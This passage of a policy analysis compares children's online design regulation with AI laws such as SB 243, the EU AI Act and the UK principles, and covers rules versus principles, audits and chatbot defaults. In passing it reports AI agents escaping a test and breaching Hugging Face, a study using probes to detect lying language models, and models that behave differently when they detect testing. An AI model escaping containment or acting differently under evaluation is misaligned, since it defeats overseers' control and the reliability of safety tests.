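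SB 243 mixes fixed and open requirements. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that the chatbot is not human. The operator must also publish a protocol for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts, and refer them to crisis services. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be minors that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for these users. From July 2027, it must report each year how often it referred users to crisis services.

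The three-hour reminder is the most rule-like requirement in any of these AI laws, but companies could weaken it in familiar ways. A notice can be small and easy to dismiss. A teenager who talks for two hours, stops and starts again may never see it, depending on when a court thinks the first conversation ended. The duty also depends on what the operator "knows" about age, and EY's audit of Meta showed how little a company may need to know if it relies on users' stated ages. Another 2025 California law, AB 1043, could reduce this problem. As enacted, it requires operating systems to pass users' age ranges to apps from 2027, and an app that receives this signal counts as knowing the user's range.

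Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, so courts will interpret phrases like "reasonable measures" case by case, after the event. New York has a similar law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, which requires reminders every three hours. The state's attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

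The EU relies on a broader ban. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, if this materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The wording is nearly as open-ended as California's "materially detrimental". The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, which is higher than for general-purpose models. The ban could plausibly cover a chatbot designed to make lonely 13-year-olds spend money. It would be much harder to apply to emotional dependence that develops without any such design.

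### Britain's five principles and no bill

The UK government set out five principles for AI in a white paper in March 2023:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

The UK's AI principles have no statutory force. The government asked existing regulators, such as the ICO, Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority, to interpret them in their own fields. The principles themselves don't require companies to produce anything, and nobody can fine a company for ignoring them.

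Some of the principles have legal force anyway, because other laws contain the same ideas. Fairness, transparency and accountability are binding duties under the UK GDPR whenever a company uses personal data. These duties allowed the ICO to question Snap about My AI. But data protection law would give a regulator little power to act if a model helped someone build a weapon.

Labour promised binding requirements for the most powerful models, and the King's Speech of July 2024 said the government would seek "appropriate legislation". The government had not published a bill by the end of 2025, so Britain had no equivalent of the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations or New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models, but developers give it access voluntarily.

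The most concrete British project is the ICO's planned code on AI and automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies make a wider range of significant decisions about people, such as refusing a loan, without human involvement. But they must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. The Act doesn't specify how informed or independent that human has to be. The new code may have the same indirect legal force as the Children's Code.

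UK ministers have moved towards more specific rules for chatbots that children use. Their plans for protecting children online include measures on AI chatbots and mandatory breaks, alongside the age limit for social media. The government is still consulting on how to close the gap in the Online Safety Act that the Grok case exposed.

### Where the provisions fall on the scale

On the scale used for the 15 standards of the Children's Code, the main AI provisions fall as follows:

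| Place on the scale | Provision | What still takes judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly a rule | EU threshold of 10^25 operations | Whether a provider can rebut the presumption |
| | US thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million | Which later changes to a model count towards the total |
| | Three-hour chatbot reminders in California | Whether the operator knows that the user is a minor |
| In between | Duty to follow one's own framework in California and New York | What the company's own words commit it to |
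| | Incident reports | Whether the event meets the definition |
| | EU Code of Practice | Which level of risk is acceptable |
| Principle | EU duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk | How much has to be done, and for which risks |
| | EU ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age | Whether the harm is significant |
| | The UK's five principles | Almost everything |

The position on the scale doesn't determine how much the public can see:

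| Law | Who interprets it first | What an outsider can check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The AI Office | The training summary and anything the provider chooses to publish | €15 million or 3% of revenue, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | The attorney general | The published framework and model reports, with redactions | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | The new state office | The same documents, and a list of developers that have filed statements | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
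| SB 243 | Users who sue, and the courts | The notices, the published protocol and, from 2027, crisis referral figures | No overall cap; at least $1,000 per violation |
| UK principles | Each regulator in its own field | Nothing specific | None of their own |

The EU has the strongest penalties, but most of what companies produce goes only to the Commission. California and New York make more public, though incident reports stay confidential and each state will publish only anonymised totals. A reader of a Californian framework can tell what a developer promised, but usually not whether its staff kept the promise. The whistleblower protections in SB 53 may matter more here than the penalties, because they cover employees who assess these risks and can see whether the developer does what it promised. The chatbot reminders are easier for outsiders to check, since a tester needs only an account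 registered to a 15-year-old and a little over three hours.

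## Which lessons carry over to general-purpose AI?

The companies that write safety frameworks for AI models are in much the same position as the platforms that wrote impact assessments for the ICO. They know far more about their products than the regulator does, and they choose what to write down. But there are few model developers, their products behave less predictably than a privacy setting, and the worst harms could be much larger. Some lessons from the Children's Code therefore carry over better than others.

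### Where the two fields are alike

In both fields, products change faster than lawmakers can write rules. Snap launched My AI at most two months after first considering a chatbot. Companies also hold most of the evidence regulators need. The ICO could not judge TikTok's recommender system without information that TikTok held, and nobody can tell from a chatbot's replies alone what its developer trained it to do.

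Lawmakers in both fields have also struggled to define which products they are regulating. Australia's minister rewrote the definition of a covered platform within four months. AI laws mostly rely on thresholds for the computing power used in training, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that this measure was already becoming a poor guide. Nearly every major law or draft was written on the assumption that models improve mainly through larger runs of pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. If companies find other ways to improve their models, a model below the threshold may be more dangerous than one above it.

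*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes regulating the company instead of the model, because the most advanced model soon becomes an ordinary one. This would also let a regulator examine models that may fall outside the EU's AI Act because a company tests them but never sells them. Someone still has to decide which companies are covered, but there are few enough that a regulator could name them, as Ofcom plans to do with large services under the UK's age limit.

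Regulators in both fields depend on what companies write about their own risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that at least 12 AI companies had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025, but that these often only implied how much risk the companies would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 10% on whether it had set numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's framework mentioned "a high overall recall rate", meaning the safeguards should catch most harmful requests, but gave no figure. A regulator would struggle to prove that a company had broken such a promise, even in California or New York, where breaking it is illegal.

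### Where the comparison breaks down

The Children's Code covers thousands of services, and few of their providers know what it requires. The few companies that develop the most capable AI models can all afford lawyers who follow AI law. This difference matters because a rule costs more to write than a principle but less to apply each time. In the invented example used earlier to explain Kaplow's theory, a rule costs 100 to write and 1 per case to apply, against 20 and 5 for a principle. If 12 developers each have to apply a duty once, a principle costs 80 in total and a rule costs 112. If each developer releases two models a year and must apply the duty to each one, the rule becomes cheaper within the first year, provided the models are similar enough for one rule to suit them all. For 2,000 companies that build chatbots on those models, a rule costs 2,100 and a principle 10,020. This favours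 rules for companies that use AI models, and broad duties for developers as long as their models keep changing in ways that rules can't anticipate.

A small number of developers is also easier to supervise. The ICO's programme for social media and video platforms used the equivalent of about 22 full-time staff. A regulator with the same number of staff could assign nearly two people to each of 12 AI developers.

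However, a single chatbot can involve several companies. The ICO held Snap responsible for My AI, for example, though the chatbot ran on OpenAI's model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) identifies a related gap in the EU, where regulators may apply one set of rules to an AI system and another to the platform that hosts it, and neither set may cover harm that comes from how the two work together. One example is a chatbot pinned above a teenager's real friends in a list of chats, where the problem comes from the combination of the model and the messaging app.

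Chatbots are also harder to inspect than settings. A tester can see within minutes whether a profile is private, and the next tester will normally see the same thing, but a chatbot may answer the same question well one day and badly the next. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in one conversation in 1,000, a tester who holds 100 conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing none, and would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At that rate, if teenagers hold a million conversations with it every day, about 1,000 will contain a dangerous reply. No company could comply with a rule that banned every dangerous reply, and a regulator could enforce a maximum failure rate only through large-scale testing.

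Finally, fines work poorly against very large harms. California and New York can recover at most $1 million for a first violation, a thousandth of the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage in their laws. Even a much larger fine would come after the damage, and a company can't pay more than it owns. Checks before release therefore matter more than they did for children's services. The ICO saw Snap's assessments only after every UK user had access to My AI.

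### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators start with broad principles for the most capable AI systems, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and write more specific rules as good practice emerges. It also recommends that governments urgently build their own expertise, and that regulators and independent experts closely watch how developers apply the principles.

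The proposal allows for some rules from the start. For example, regulators can already list the information developers must report about their models. Duties to prevent misuse should stay abstract for longer, because the best techniques are still changing. Oversight would be much closer than anything the ICO attempted. Before releasing a system, a developer might have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Some officials might work permanently in developers' offices.

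Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind this advice and say that a more rule-based approach might be better if any of them is wrong. The record on children's services supports some of them better than others:

| Assumption | Children's services | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | True of recommender systems and chatbots, but not of showing a child's location to strangers | True of the most capable models |
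| Many safety practices are new | True of the better age checks, but not of private accounts | True of tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Companies are best placed to improve safety practices | Doubtful, since Dailymotion had not thought of some changes until the ICO suggested them | More plausible, since developers employ many leading safety researchers |
| Companies' incentives differ from the public interest | True where protection costs them attention or advertising | Likely, since competition rewards speed |
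| Regulators lack expertise and information | True | True |
| Regulators can judge companies' practices more easily than write detailed rules | True of Snap's assessments, but not shown for recommender systems | Depends on what regulators can inspect |
| Companies can cope with legal uncertainty | False for many small services | True of leading developers, but not of many companies that use their models |

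The proposal depends most on the assumption that regulators can judge companies' practices more easily than they can write rules. The ICO was able to judge Snap's assessments, but it has not yet done the same for a recommender system. An AI regulator will probably find it easy to spot a missing test or an unexplained rating, but much harder to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The Children's Code tests only part of the proposal, because the ICO did not supervise companies closely at first. The ICO also took about four and a half years to turn its flexible standard on age into firm rules. At that pace, the EU duties for AI models that began in August 2025 would not produce firm rules until early 2030. The EU has moved faster in some areas, since its Code of Practice already sets deadlines for reporting incidents.

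Schuett and colleagues do not set a date or a test for moving from principles to rules, and a regulator short of money has a reason to stay with principles. Lawmakers could set a deadline, perhaps two years after a duty begins, for the regulator to write a specific rule or publish its reasons for waiting.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recommends principles-based requirements of this kind for the UK. It also warns that developers might leave the UK market if the government required more of them than they already do elsewhere. Some platforms did leave when the ICO questioned them, but they were much smaller than the leading AI developers.

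### The case for rules from the start

Most legal scholars who favour strict rules for AI also want flexible duties. In *Against AI Half Measures*, Hartzog, Richards and colleagues propose duties of loyalty and care for companies that build and use AI, along with outright bans on some practices, including emotion recognition, social scoring, and fully automated hiring and firing. They argue that companies have turned audits and assessments into box-checking, and that lawmakers who begin with such procedures never ask whether a system should exist.

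Their main example is facial recognition. While lawmakers and companies first responded to it with transparency, ethical principles and requests for consent, companies collected huge numbers of images of faces from the internet. The record of children's design regulation supports this argument about timing. Platforms readily changed settings that were worth little to them, but not the recommender systems that their businesses had come to depend on. Regulators who want to stop companies from choosing adverts based on what teenagers tell a chatbot will face less resistance if they act before those adverts become a major source of income.

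Competition is another reason for common safety thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that each developer has chosen its own thresholds for stronger safeguards, with limited justification, and that outsiders often can't compare or audit them. A company with weak thresholds can therefore claim to be as careful as its rivals, who then come under pressure to weaken theirs. Common thresholds would reduce that pressure if regulators enforced them on every developer. Ofcom saw the effect of uneven compliance when pornography sites without age checks gained users from sites that had them.

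Choosing the right threshold is difficult. AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the underlying risk. Another worried that setting red lines too early could hinder useful work.

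Under Australia's age limit, more children lost their accounts than stopped using the platforms, which shows that a precise limit can fall short of its purpose. A limit on the computing power used to train a model could fall short in the same way if developers reached the same capability by other means.

### The case for keeping duties broad

Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that fixed rules will never suit AI as a whole, because companies use it for too many purposes and keep changing it. For example, they say a ban on using race in an AI system would not prevent discrimination if the system could infer race from postcodes. They prefer "management-based regulation", which requires each company to identify its risks, plan how to reduce them, check the results and update the plan. Regulators or outside auditors can then inspect the plans.

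Some evidence from other industries supports this approach. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found that toxic air pollution was lower in American states that made factories plan how to prevent it, and that foodborne illnesses fell after food producers had to write safety plans. They add that good results are not guaranteed.

The comparison with food and pollution is limited because officials in those fields can count cases of food poisoning and measure emissions to find out whether the plans work. The ICO mostly checked whether companies had considered risks and recorded their decisions, and it has no comparable measure of harm to children. AI regulators will have the same problem with many harms. Planning duties are likely to work better where someone outside the company measures the result, for example by testing how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice.

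*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues for doing less, because laws written for one technology become brittle and protect established companies, while general principles developed by courts can adapt to new technologies. The UK record supports part of this, since data protection law from 2018 already covered Snapchat's My AI. But courts usually act only after someone has been hurt and can prove the cause. A teenager who slowly comes to depend on a chatbot may never be able to prove that it caused them harm.

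The two sides therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. Coglianese and Crum accept narrow rules for well-understood risks, such as requiring chatbots to answer requests for self-harm instructions with crisis hotline details. They differ from Hartzog and colleagues mainly on who should bear the risk when evidence is poor. Hartzog and colleagues would make companies justify dangerous systems before releasing them, while Coglianese and Crum would generally let companies proceed if they monitored the risks. The record of children's design regulation favours the stricter position where a company would find it hard to give up a practice later, and the more permissive one where a regulator can still correct a mistake easily.

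### What could an AI regulator check that the ICO could not?

An AI regulator can test products much more easily than the ICO can. What a recommender system shows a child depends on what that child and millions of other people have watched, so an outsider can't easily repeat a test. A regulator with access to a chatbot can ask it the same question thousands of times, posing as a 13-year-old and as an adult, and compare the answers. But it has to test the product that children use, including the company's instructions and filters, not just the underlying model.

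Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested what auditors gain from different kinds of access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job, and varied how much of the audited model's internal activity the probe could see, how many questions it could ask, and how large it was, as a measure of the auditor's computing power.

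| What the probe had to detect | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| How differently a model treated two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | More questions and computing power |
| Whether the developer had reported the model's real answer, or its answer to something else | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to the model's internal activity |
| Whether a chatbot-style model was lying | Four large language models | Access to one internal layer, with modest gains from more questions and computing power |

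The results suggest that a regulator can do some audits well even if a company refuses it access to a model's internals, as long as it can ask enough questions. It needs internal access when the company might be giving it false evidence. The ICO never had a way to test for false evidence, and EY published too little about its check on YouTube's age sorting for anyone else to do so. But only the lie detection test used large language models, and its probes were less reliable on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. More internal access did not always help with those lies.

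*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance that an audit of a leading AI developer could provide. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. The second uses more confidential information and covers the company's risks as a whole. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Even an ambitious regulator would therefore have to trust some of what a developer tells it.

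An accurate finding can also become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger new reviews, and automated monitoring would cover the parts that change fastest. They also want auditors to depend less on fees from the companies they audit, because that dependence is a weakness of audits under the Digital Services Act.

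Current practice is a long way from this. After OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and breached Hugging Face, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices, Goyal and colleagues report. Six days is only slightly longer than the ICO's auditors spend interviewing staff at a games company. The researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

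### Protective defaults for a chatbot

Adults may use a general-purpose chatbot for work while teenagers use the same one for homework and conversation. For under-18s, the equivalent of a private profile would be a chatbot that, by default, did not remember past conversations, use them to train models, or present itself as a friend.

Rules suit the first two well. Both are on-off settings, so a tester can check whether memory is off, though checking whether conversations are used for training requires access to company records. Thousands of companies that build chatbots face the same question and would benefit from a clear answer. On children's services, companies changed settings like these fastest.

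The record of children's design regulation also shows how companies might weaken such a rule. An app has to use a button to nudge a child into changing a setting, but a chatbot can ask in conversation. It might tell a lonely 14-year-old that it could be a better friend if it remembered their chats. A second rule could let users change protective settings only in a menu and forbid the chatbot from suggesting the change. Regulators should also ask companies what share of teenagers still have the protections on after three months.

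The third default is less clear-cut, because a chatbot can be friendly in many ways without claiming to be a friend. A rule could ban named features, such as the label "AI best friend", but a principle would have to cover tone. The company also needs to know who is under 18, unless it gives everyone the same protections, as the Children's Code allows. But adults who use the chatbot for work would lose more if it had no memory than most app users lose from having location sharing off.

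### Detrimental use

The code's standard on detrimental use of data has to remain a principle for chatbots, since nobody can list every harmful conversation in advance. It should also cover the product's design, because a chatbot's tone can encourage dependence.

The standard also covers uses of data that go against government advice, and lawmakers should copy that part. When a health authority publishes advice about chatbots and teenagers' sleep, for example, a standard worded this way would cover uses of data that go against it, without an amendment. The standard would become more specific as evidence accumulated.

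The part that depends on evidence of harm would protect children slowly, since researchers are still studying emotional dependence on chatbots. The duty of loyalty that Hartzog and colleagues propose could help. It forbids a company from benefiting itself at the expense of people who trust it. A regulator would have to prove only that the company had designed the chatbot to prolong conversations for its own gain, against a teenager's interests, and not that the teenager had become dependent. Proving that would require internal documents and information about what the company trained the model to do. In the US, lawmakers would also have to word the duty more precisely than California worded its children's code.

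Some dangers are clear enough for a rule now, including self-harm, for which Coglianese and Crum accept one. That rule should specify a result rather than a feature, because Instagram's blocks on self-harm searches were easy to get round. A regulator could require a chatbot to give crisis information in a minimum share of test conversations, including ones with slang, misspellings and a long build-up, and could change the tests regularly.

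### Impact assessments

Rules work well for whether a company must do an assessment, when, and what it must cover. A regulator can easily prove that an assessment is missing, as the ICO did in its cases against Reddit and MediaLab. For a chatbot, the rule should require the company to send its assessment to the regulator before launch. Judging by My AI, doing the assessment would delay most products by weeks. The company should also have to update the assessment in certain cases, such as when it changes the model, adds memory, or gets evidence that many more children are using the chatbot than expected.

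The model's developer should have to give companies like Snap its test results for younger users, including failure rates. Otherwise each company has to guess at the risks of a model it did not build. A rule can specify the format so that results are comparable across products.

Regulators will still have to use judgement to decide whether the assessment is good enough. A rule can require a company to rate the risk that teenagers will rely on the chatbot for emotional support, but it can't determine whether "medium" is the right rating. For My AI, the ICO checked whether the company had made reasonable enquiries. That check is too weak for a product with millions of young users unless the regulator also tests the product and compares the results with the company's predictions. American states would have to limit their requirements mostly to facts, such as test results.

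### Where the children's record gives no guidance

The ICO learned from recurring problems, such as public profiles, missing age checks and poor assessments. Its mistakes harmed some children, but it could correct them to protect others. Kaplow's framework supports this sort of learning, since a regulator that waits to see ten real cases can write better guidance. But if one of those ten cases is a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, or a weapon that kills thousands of people, the harm from waiting could far exceed the benefit of a better rule.

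The remedies don't carry over either. When Imgur closed to UK users, British children could no longer see harmful images on it, but if an AI developer withdraws from the UK, criminals elsewhere can still use its model to attack British companies. Age limits, parental controls and protective defaults protect a product's users, whereas the victims of catastrophic misuse may never have used it.

Other fields offer better precedents. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea of intolerable risk to arms control, international humanitarian law and the oversight of dangerous life sciences research. American nuclear regulation began with specific rules written by the regulator's experts and later moved towards principles. Schuett and colleagues discuss it as a counterexample to their own proposal, which assumes that AI regulators do not yet have that expertise.

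Existing bans on AI offer only limited help with banning dangerous capabilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that governments outside the leading AI powers mostly prohibit particular uses of general-purpose AI. The international debate on red lines concentrates on capabilities, and the proposed rules would require developers to show before release that a model lacks a specified dangerous capability. The children's codes also regulate uses and designs, so enforcing them gives regulators no experience with capability bans.

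Proving that a model lacks a capability is also much harder than showing that a setting is off. Testers who see no failures in 3,000 attempts can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. To show that it is below one in a million, they would need about 3 million attempts without a failure. These figures hold only if the tests resemble what a determined attacker would try and the model does not behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.
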